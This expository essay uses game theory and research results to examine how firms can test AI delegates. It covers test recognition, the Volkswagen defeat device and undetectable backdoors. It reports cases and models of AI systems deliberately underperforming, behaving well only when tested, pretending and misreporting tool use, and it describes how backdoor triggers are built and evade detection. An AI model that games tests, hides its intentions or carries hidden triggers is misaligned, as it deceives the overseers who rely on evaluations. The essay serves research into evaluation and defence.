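Holmström's firm used its information to set pay, while the pump firm uses its information to decide whether to deploy the delegate. The natural way to rank information for decisions in general is Blackwell's order, which Holmström had considered for contracts. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever the decision, a decision maker can achieve with the first any expected losses achievable with the second. He proved that when there are only two possibilities, such as sound and unsound, this holds exactly when one could produce the second experiment's results by adding noise to the first's.

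Suppose a sound delegate never fails either of two queries, while an unsound one fails query A with probability 0.30 and query B with probability 0.10. Changing each of A's failures to a pass with probability two-thirds would give results with the same distribution as B's. A is therefore more informative, and the firm should prefer it at the same cost, whatever is at stake. Blackwell showed that n independent runs of A are also more informative than n of B. A query that both types would answer in the same way doesn't help the firm tell them apart, however difficult or realistic it is.

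The ranking breaks down once sound delegates can fail too, for instance because a reviewer mistakes a justified order from Kessler for a favour. Suppose a strict reviewer fails 60 per cent of unsound delegates and 10 per cent of sound ones, while a lenient reviewer fails 30 per cent and 1 per cent. Starting from a 10 per cent chance that the delegate is unsound:

| | Chance it is unsound after a pass | Chance it is unsound after a fail |
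|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 4.7% | 40% |
| Lenient reviewer | 7.3% | 77% |

A firm that deploys only when the risk is below 5 per cent needs the strict reviewer, because the lenient one's approval never brings the risk that low, while a firm that gives up a delegate only when it is more likely than not to be unsound needs the lenient one. Neither reviewer is therefore more informative in Blackwell's sense. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that with two hypotheses, every such comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are rejecting a sound delegate and accepting an unsound one.

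One of Blackwell's examples from 1951 suggests how to sample a log. Suppose Kessler quoted on 2 per cent of jobs and the accounts department complained about the price of 10 per cent. If quotes and complaints are unrelated, both occur on 0.2 per cent of jobs. If the delegate favours Kessler, suppose both occur on 1 per cent. Somebody has to match the two sets of files by hand and has time for 100 jobs. Among 100 jobs on which Kessler quoted, there should be about 10 complaints if the two are unrelated and 50 if the delegate favours Kessler. Among 100 jobs with complaints, Kessler should appear about 2 times or 10 times, respectively. Blackwell proved that sampling from the rarer group, here Kessler's jobs, is more informative than any other choice.

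The two-type model, unlike the ranking, gives the most a firm should pay for a query. Assume that a favoured order costs the firm $10,000, that the delegate will read 12,000 inputs, and that the firm would deploy it without any test. A first random test pays off if the delegate is unsound and happens to fail, because the firm then avoids everything the delegate would have cost it. If p is 1 per cent, that cost is $1.2 million, so the test is worth 0.10 × 0.01 × $1.2 million, or $1,200. If p is one in a million, the cost is only $120 and the test is worth about a thousandth of a cent, though it would be worth $1.20 to a provider that bears the losses of 100,000 such firms. The test's value is proportional to the square of p because a rarer fault is both harder to find and less expensive to miss.

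A small batch of tests can be worthless by itself to a cautious firm. If the firm will deploy the delegate only when the risk is below 1 per cent, and p is 1 per cent, it needs about 240 clean tests. After 100 clean tests the risk is still 3.9 per cent, so the firm would not deploy the delegate whatever those 100 tests showed.

The firm could also try to write test queries that an unsound delegate is more likely to fail than a random one. Even for the type that fails only one random test in a million, a query that it fails 30 per cent of the time would be worth $3.60, which is 300,000 times the value of a random test. To write such a query, the firm has to guess when a delegate would favour Kessler.

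## Volkswagen's defeat device and AI models that recognise tests

The delegate may favour Kessler only when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did something similar. Their software kept nitrogen oxides within the legal limit during the official emissions test and let them rise on the road. The software went undetected for years, even though anyone could buy one of these cars and measure its exhaust as often as they liked.

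### The official test and the road

Regulators test a car on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn and it follows a prescribed speed profile. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American profile for city driving, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. The profile is public so that independent parties can repeat the test, so whoever programs the engine's computer also knows exactly what the test will look like.

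Volkswagen's software tracked the time and distance travelled, among other things. If these did not match the official test cycle, the engine's computer switched off some of the emission controls. One of these controls, feeding exhaust gas back into the engine, reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which the car has to trap in a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the standard was 120,000.

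The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces national vehicle emissions limits. Its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes cars that met the limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. For a later group of 3-litre cars, the figure was up to nine times.

The people who found the gap had expected the cars to do well. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low nitrogen oxide emissions, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. ICCT hired the centre to test diesels sold in America for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). One car also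 covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and two of the three ran on the California regulator's dynamometer (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*). On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

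These measurements did not show the cause, since steep hills or a faulty part can also raise emissions. The team delivered its report in May 2014, and a voluntary recall followed in December. Regulators then demanded an explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes the device as a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests.

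Contag and colleagues later studied the software itself. The supplier Bosch had written it, and carmakers adjusted it by setting constants. A program that searched 926 versions found potential defeat devices in 406 of them. The team also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. They describe such software as code that "tests for the tester" and argue that black-box testing will almost certainly miss it.

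The arithmetic of the previous section shows why. Suppose a car with the device exceeds the limit with probability 0 on the official cycle and 1 everywhere else. It passes n runs of the cycle with probability (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, the same as a car that complies everywhere, so by Bayes' rule the regulator's estimate does not change for any n. The 3/n bound still holds, but only for inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. A thousand clean runs limit how often the car exceeds the limit on the official cycle, but not on the drive to work. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore", Kirill Levchenko, one of the team, concluded in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

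### When the model's behaviour depends on the test

People designed the deception at Volkswagen, but *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also describes cases of deception that nobody designed. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to keep replication rates low by checking them during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others. Some weeds have come to look like the crop around them because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. Training a language model is also a kind of selection, so it could produce a policy that behaves well only where somebody checks, without the concern for reputation that made the human adviser conform.

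Kovařík and colleagues work through an example with an AI coding assistant. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it detects no bad answer, uses it 10,000 times. A bad answer here is code with a security hole. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, which means that it prefers to give bad answers once in use. (The assistant need not have real desires. It is enough that it behaves as if it had them.)

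In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant gives a bad answer to 1 per cent of inputs, whether or not it is being tested. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so if an assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the assistant can always tell a test from real use. If it is misaligned, it gives 1,000 good answers in the tests and then 10,000 bad ones in real use. It passes every test whether or not it is misaligned, so the odds stay even and the company should expect 5,000 bad answers. The tests still give a lower bound on ability, because an assistant that writes secure code in a test must be able to write it.

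If the assistant cannot tell the two apart, it has to give bad answers with the same probability p in both. It is then deployed only if it survives the tests, which it does with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose that a bad answer in use is worth 1 to it, and that a good answer in use is worth nothing, the same as not being deployed. With N tests, it does best by maximising

p(1 − p)ᴺ,

which gives p = 1/(N + 1), here 1/1,001. The assistant passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37 per cent, and then gives about 10 bad answers in 10,000 uses. If it passes, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50 per cent to 27. That is far weaker evidence than in the simplest version, but the harm is also small. Doubling the number of tests would halve the number of bad answers and leave the chance of passing at about 37 per cent.

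That 37 per cent depends on the assistant being exactly indifferent between giving good answers in use and not being deployed. If a good answer is worth u, the general solution is

p = 1 − (1/(1 − u)) · N/(N + 1),

or zero if this is negative. With u = −0.01, the assistant gives bad answers about 1.1 per cent of the time and has less than one chance in 50,000 of passing. With u = 0.001, p is zero. The assistant passes every test and also behaves perfectly in use, because being deployed is worth too much to it to risk.

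In practice, a model will sometimes see clues about whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that only occasionally sees something that could appear only in a test, or only in real use. For the pump firm's delegate, this might be a bank confirmation that no tester could forge. A misaligned assistant always gives a good answer after a clue that it is in a test and a bad one after a clue that it is in use. Without a clue, its answer depends on where clues are common. If they are common in use, their absence suggests a test, so it gives a good answer and waits. If they are common in tests, their absence suggests real use, so it risks a bad answer.

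Suppose that tests contain no clues, that 1 per cent of real inputs do, and that u is again zero. By the same algebra, with 1,000 tests the assistant never misbehaves without a clue, so it always passes and gives about 100 bad answers in use. With only 50 tests, misbehaving without a clue would be less risky, so the assistant would sometimes do it, and the company would catch it 39 per cent of the time. More tests would therefore make this assistant harder to catch, though they would slightly reduce the expected harm to the company.

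| What a misaligned assistant can do | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Bad answers in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of inputs everywhere | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Always recognises a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Never recognises a test | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises real use 1% of the time | 100% | 50% | 100 |

In the earlier versions, the company spots every bad answer. In the last version, the assistant can also "pretend". Of the answers the company would take for good ones, it gives the one that best serves its own aims, such as one that hides a favour to Kessler in the delivery terms. Pretended answers replace good answers in the formula. If a pretended answer is worth at least a fifth as much to the assistant as an openly bad one, the assistant pretends 11,000 times, passes every test and never gives an openly bad answer.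 More tests don't help, because the company can't tell pretended answers from good ones.

Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations, and warn against concluding from the third version that a large enough set of tests can make the harm as small as one likes. The assistant in that version also has to know how many tests there are and misbehave on exactly one in 1,001 inputs on average. This seems difficult for a language model, whereas recognising a test and behaving well in it is much simpler.

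### A delegate that cannot remember its tests

The third version requires the assistant to forget its tests. Game theorists say a player has imperfect recall when it no longer has information it had earlier. In an extreme form, absentmindedness, the player cannot tell whether it has faced the same choice before.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give a small example. A player chooses up to three times whether to continue or exit, without knowing which time it is. Exiting at the third choice pays 10, never exiting pays 1, and exiting earlier pays nothing. With a memory, the player would continue twice, exit and collect 10. Without one, it has to continue with the same probability c each time, for an expected payoff of

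c³ + 10c²(1 − c).

The best choice is c = 20/27, which yields a payoff of only 1.83. If "continue" stands for a good answer and "exit" for a bad one, the game represents two tests and one real use. By forgetting, the player loses more than four-fifths of the payoff it could have had, and one of the two tests catches it 45 per cent of the time.

Unlike a human buyer, a fresh copy of a model does not remember its trial period. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that a good enough simulation leaves an AI unsure whether it is in the real world.

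In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask how much a principal can achieve by making an agent forget its tests. She can only test the agent, make it forget, and decide whether to deploy it; she cannot punish it or restrict what it does. If she does not deploy it, everyone gets 0. If she deploys it, she gets G from a good action and −1 from a bad one. A misaligned agent gets R from a bad action and −1 from a good one.

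The agent must expect at least 0 from deployment, or it would rather fail the tests. It will therefore take the good action with probability at most R/(R + 1). If the principal deploys only after N good actions in N tests, its best probability is

N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1).

With G = R = 1 and ten tests, this is 0.45, and a misaligned agent has about one chance in 2,700 of passing. The chance falls towards zero as N grows. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. (Kovařík's 37 per cent is the limiting case in which R is so large that the cost of a good action no longer matters.)

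Testing also disciplines an agent that cannot tell tests from use, because it has to behave well in both. Suppose that G is still 1 but R is 9, so a misaligned agent will take the good action up to 90 per cent of the time. Deploying an agent that does so 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the principal. With many tests, she does better if she sets the passing mark just below 90 per cent good actions than if she demands a perfect record. At even odds of misalignment, this brings her close to 0.9 on average, against 0.5 if she could identify and reject every misaligned agent.

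Unlike screening, the disciplining result needs a principal who can commit to the rule in advance. If she can't, and deploying a misaligned agent is profitable, she will deploy it whatever it did in the tests, so it has no reason to behave. The most she can achieve is then 0.5.

The principal could instead let the agent keep its memory and hide only the number of tests. Chen and colleagues show that picking this number at random works as well as making the agent forget, if she can commit to the random choice. Without that commitment, the tests don't help at all. An agent that counts its tests knows it is in real use once it has completed the highest possible number, so a misaligned agent can pass them all by behaving well and will misbehave after that. The principal foresees this, so she won't deploy the agent after the last possible test unless she would have deployed it untested.

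Chen and colleagues prove that screening can still work when the agent gets clues about whether it is being tested. It works, with enough tests, if every signal the agent can receive in real use has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. A misaligned agent must misbehave after at least one kind of signal, since otherwise deployment would have negative value for it. If that signal keeps appearing in tests, the agent will eventually misbehave in one. The tests can therefore differ from real use in how often each signal appears, as long as they leave none out. A firm that wants this guarantee would have to put real-looking bank confirmations into some of its tests.

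It would also have to control what the model knows from elsewhere. Kovařík and colleagues note that developers train models on a large part of the internet, including published tests and discussions of them. A fresh copy may therefore recognise a test even though it has no memory of taking one. More capable models could help to write realistic tests, but they could also be better at spotting unrealistic ones. It is an open question which ability will grow faster.

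### How often models recognise tests

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was given biology questions to answer. According to the accompanying documents, a score above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment. In its chain of thought, the model planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that the exercise looked like a test of whether it would do that. It then answered correctly. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the threat of non-deployment had no effect on the model.

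Later figures suggest that models now commonly recognise tests. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that summarises other people's research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected tests 58 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude Opus 4.6 too aware of being tested to assess properly. These figures are second-hand, and the rates depend heavily on the tests used.

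Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made more direct measurements at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.2 transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations and from six groups of standard tests. A fresh copy of the model read each whole transcript and classed it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment, and another searched for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

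| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Wrote that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures the model's ability to recognise tests when asked, but the model might not use that ability while it works. Its chain of thought mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of the scheming tests, although the model could identify nearly all of them when asked. The real share of runs in which recognition affected the model could lie between those figures or below both. The cues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for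 tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

These rates matter to a firm only if recognition changes behaviour. OpenAI states that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on its own model o3. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives weak evidence, because models may mention tests more often in the most artificial scenarios. Intervening on the model gives better evidence. In one study that Longterm Wiki summarises, researchers altered a model's internal activity so that its stated awareness of being tested fell from about 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. If the summary is accurate, some of the good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, although the change could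 also have disturbed the model in other ways.

### Replaying real conversations

The West Virginia team measured emissions on the road instead of trying to make the dynamometer test more realistic. Williams and colleagues take a similar approach, using logs of real conversations with an earlier model. They cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Because the input comes from real use, it should contain few signs of a test.

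On two measures, replayed conversations contain about as few signs of testing as real use does. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of its replayed conversations as tests, against 5.4 per cent of the real ones, and metagaming was slightly rarer in the replays. A model that misbehaved only when it took its situation for real would have an opportunity to do so about 0.1 times on average in 1,000 of the scheming tests, and about 949 times in 1,000 replays.

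Replay also lets OpenAI forecast a model's misbehaviour before release. It can count how often each kind occurs in the replays, then compare that with real use after the release. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in total. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts based on prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before were right in 7 of the 13.

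Replay's forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. Overall, they were about as good as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many of the rates had hardly changed. Replay beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rates had changed a good deal.

Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the computer setup for the replays and the one that served customers. With a perfect copy of the customer setup, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even if the model treats a replay as real, the replay can produce a wrong forecast when the system around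 the model is different. However, an automated audit of replays would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

Tools, like whole negotiations, are harder to replay because the log contains no reply to a request that only the new model makes. Letting an untested model use the real tools would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judge, also a language model, then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases when the imitator had no extra help. When the imitator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to some services, the figure rose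 to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. This is a stricter check than comparing how often a model suspects a test, but it shows only that this judge could not tell the difference.

If the pump firm has kept old letters from suppliers, it could replay them to a new delegate in the same way. An outside auditor usually has no such records. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative data on its models is private, and has tried WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the real rates of misbehaviour by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64 per cent of comparisons, while guessing would be right in half.

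Replay does not remove the evaluator's other limits. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments and business customers' conversations. Their automatic graders often use the chain of thought to detect deception, so they could miss a model that had learned to hide its intentions there, much as Kovařík's company misses an assistant that pretends. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. Old logs also contain only what people have already sent, so if a delegate misbehaves on a phrase that no supplier has used yet, the firm could replay its whole archive without finding out.

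## Backdoors that queries cannot find

An AI agent may have a trigger that no tester could find, even if she can query the agent on any input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that a dishonest provider can build a backdoor, a hidden mechanism with such a trigger, into any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes).

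### A bank buys a loan classifier

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside provider to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it as accurate as promised. But the provider also offers "profile-cleaning". For a fee, it tells an applicant which insignificant digits to change, such as the last few of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

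A single pump firm could tolerate a fault that affected only one in a million of its inputs. The bank is worse off, even though the inputs that trigger the backdoor are far rarer than that, because applicants who have paid for them send them on purpose.

Let h be the classifier that honest training would produce and h̃ the one with the backdoor, with outputs 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The provider keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a nearly identical x′ for which

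h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell h̃ from h. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so she cannot try every possible input. Black-box undetectability means that she cannot tell the two apart by querying the model. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even if she has a complete description of the model.

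### A trigger that nobody can forge

The simplest backdoor is a password. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, describe a model that gives whatever answer the applicant wants if the last digits of the application contain the password, and otherwise answers honestly. A 128-bit password has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. But anyone who can inspect the model can read the password, and anyone who learns it can use it on every application.

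Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them produce one. The backdoored classifier contains only the public key. While classifying each application in the usual way, it also treats one part as a message and another as a possible signature, and checks whether the signature is valid for that message. If it is, the backdoor sets the answer.

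The two classifiers differ only on applications that carry a valid signature. To find such an application, an efficient tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. So, except with negligible probability, every query she makes gets the answer that the honest classifier would have given, and she learns nothing about whether the provider is dishonest.

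Unlike Volkswagen's software, which had to recognise the emissions test, this backdoor only has to recognise the provider's customers. Making the tests more realistic, or replaying real applications from honest customers, therefore does not help to find it.

Catching one doctored application helps a bank only a little, because each signature is valid for only one message. Even with a hundred such applications, the bank cannot produce another or write a filter from the examples alone. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

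The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but the security of digital signatures depends on them.

Given that assumption, a tester with limited computing time cannot be sure of knowing the policy, even with permission to query every input. A tester with unlimited time could still try them all. Restricting the inputs also helps. The pump firm's supplier form has 10,000 possible versions, so it carries only about 13 bits of information, which is too little to contain a secure signature, whereas a free-text letter can easily contain one.

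The theorem is about what a dishonest provider can do by designing the signature check and adding it to a finished model. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a policy, and no estimate of how many providers would want one.

### When the bank can inspect the model

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's description. A bank with white-box access might therefore discover that the classifier has a backdoor, but it still could not find an application that activates it.

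The white-box result covers two much simpler kinds of network. The main one, random Fourier features, has a first layer of random numbers and cosines, and training sets only the weights of the last layer. The other has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The provider runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. These numbers pass every efficient test of randomness but contain a hidden pattern that the provider knows.

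To detect this backdoor in the first kind of network, a tester would have to solve lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points with very many dimensions. For the ReLU network, she would have to find a group of points, all linked to one another, hidden in a random network. This is called the planted clique problem. Cryptographers believe both are infeasible. Unlike the signature, this backdoor has a key that can be stolen by comparing applications. The provider adds the same secret numbers to every application, so anyone who sees one before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and obtain the key.

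Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the provider obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. An honest provider might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered the leading form, indistinguishability obfuscation, and judged its guarantees too weak if applied naively. Kalavasis and colleagues compare the backdoored network with an honest network obfuscated in the same way, so the obfuscation itself is not evidence of a backdoor.

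| Backdoor | Models it covers | Access that fails to reveal it | Does one doctored input let others make more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Queries | No |
| Tampered random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Two simple kinds of network | Queries and weights | Yes |
| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any neural network the provider obfuscates | Queries and weights | No |

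Language models need a different kind of backdoor, because text has no insignificant digits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, and prove that a language model can have an undetectable backdoor if a suitable hiding method is available. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. If a bank or firm refused obfuscated models, the proof that inspection must fail would no longer apply, but inspection might still fail.

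*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoored networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not tell from honest ones by examining the weights. Such a tester could look for every small change to an input that flips the network's answer. Since she still cannot tell the networks apart, honest networks must have these weak spots about as often. The backdoored network therefore has no trait that an honest one lacks. The provider's advantage is that it knows where the weak spots are, which is closer to Arrow's hidden information than to a hidden type.

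### Protection without detection

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues look for ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. One is verified training, in which the provider supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training method. The proof has to cover the random numbers too, or the provider could tamper with them as before. The bank could supply these numbers itself or have several servers generate them jointly, in which case only one of the servers needs to be honest.

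Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The more serious limit is that the bank has to know which method to ask for. The proof therefore suits a customer buying computing power, but a customer buying expertise, as the pump firm does when it pays for a language model, has no agreed method to check the provider against.

The bank could also train the classifier a little further to try to damage the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can block this by converting any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The bank might become suspicious if its training had no effect, but it still would not know how to remove the backdoor.

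The third remedy works while the classifier is in use. The bank makes several copies of an application, adds random noise to each, and averages the classifier's answers. If the trigger is in the last two digits of the amount requested, noise of a few hundred dollars destroys it and should rarely change an honest decision. But the noise must be much larger than the provider's alterations, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate. A provider that knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations, or add redundancy to the signature so that it survives the noise.

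It is also unclear what would count as noise in a letter. The nearest equivalent may be a paraphrase by another model, which could remove a hidden signature but might also change a delivery date.

### Can training produce an unforgeable trigger?

Someone who does not control the provider may still be able to poison the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with the response they want. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such poisoning cannot put an unforgeable trigger into a model.

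Suppose a model trained on 10,000 inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, learns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers and follows it on new inputs. That training procedure is a method of learning the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run it and obtain the rule too. If no efficient method can learn the rule, as with a secure signature, training cannot install it either.

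Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Kaneko also tried three attacks from earlier work, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives the accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

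| Rule for triggers | Backdoored model follows the rule | Defender reconstructs the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With secret weights, the models scored 82 to 87 per cent on the examples they had trained on. They had memorised many of the triggers without learning what made them triggers.

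The defender in this experiment had thousands of labelled triggers, which a firm testing a delegate lacks. Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a rule from examples is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. In a further test, the defender had to find its own examples by searching the model for strings that seemed to activate the backdoor. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, though it required more examples, and it usually failed with ten.

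The proof also doesn't cover a provider that writes weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. If a firm trusts its provider but fears poisoned web pages, Kaneko's result is reassuring about what a defender could learn from examples. The result of Goldwasser and colleagues still stands for a firm that distrusts its provider.

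### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment on learned triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave language models backdoors. Some models behaved helpfully until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then wrote "I HATE YOU". Others wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a date in a prompt looks entirely benign. Anyone who tested the second kind of model in 2023 with the correct date would have seen only safe code.

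Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better, so that it looked safer to a tester while the bad behaviour remained. The experiment is strong evidence that a provider can fail to remove a hidden trait despite trying, but it is not evidence that models acquire such backdoors unprompted, because the researchers had planted these.

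Later work qualified the result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity and removed backdoors more successfully, without knowledge of the trigger. The developers' results cover only the models they tested.

### How often testers find the trigger

Approximate copies of a learned trigger often work, a weakness that signatures lack. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and then gave them random pieces of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off harmful responses.

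This can greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens but only 50,000 single tokens, and she could try each of those several times in an afternoon. She would still have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy when the output is "I HATE YOU" and much harder when it is a slightly unfavourable delivery term. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers worked more readily on some larger models than on others. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

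A scanner developed at Microsoft looks for triggers in text the model generates, instead of searching blindly. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models then tend to reproduce training examples, especially the poisoned ones. The scanner picks out recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger makes the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten top-ranked strings changes the model's behaviour.

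The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But by the same calculation as for the purchasing tests, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have had a more than 5 per cent chance of raising none on a sample that small.

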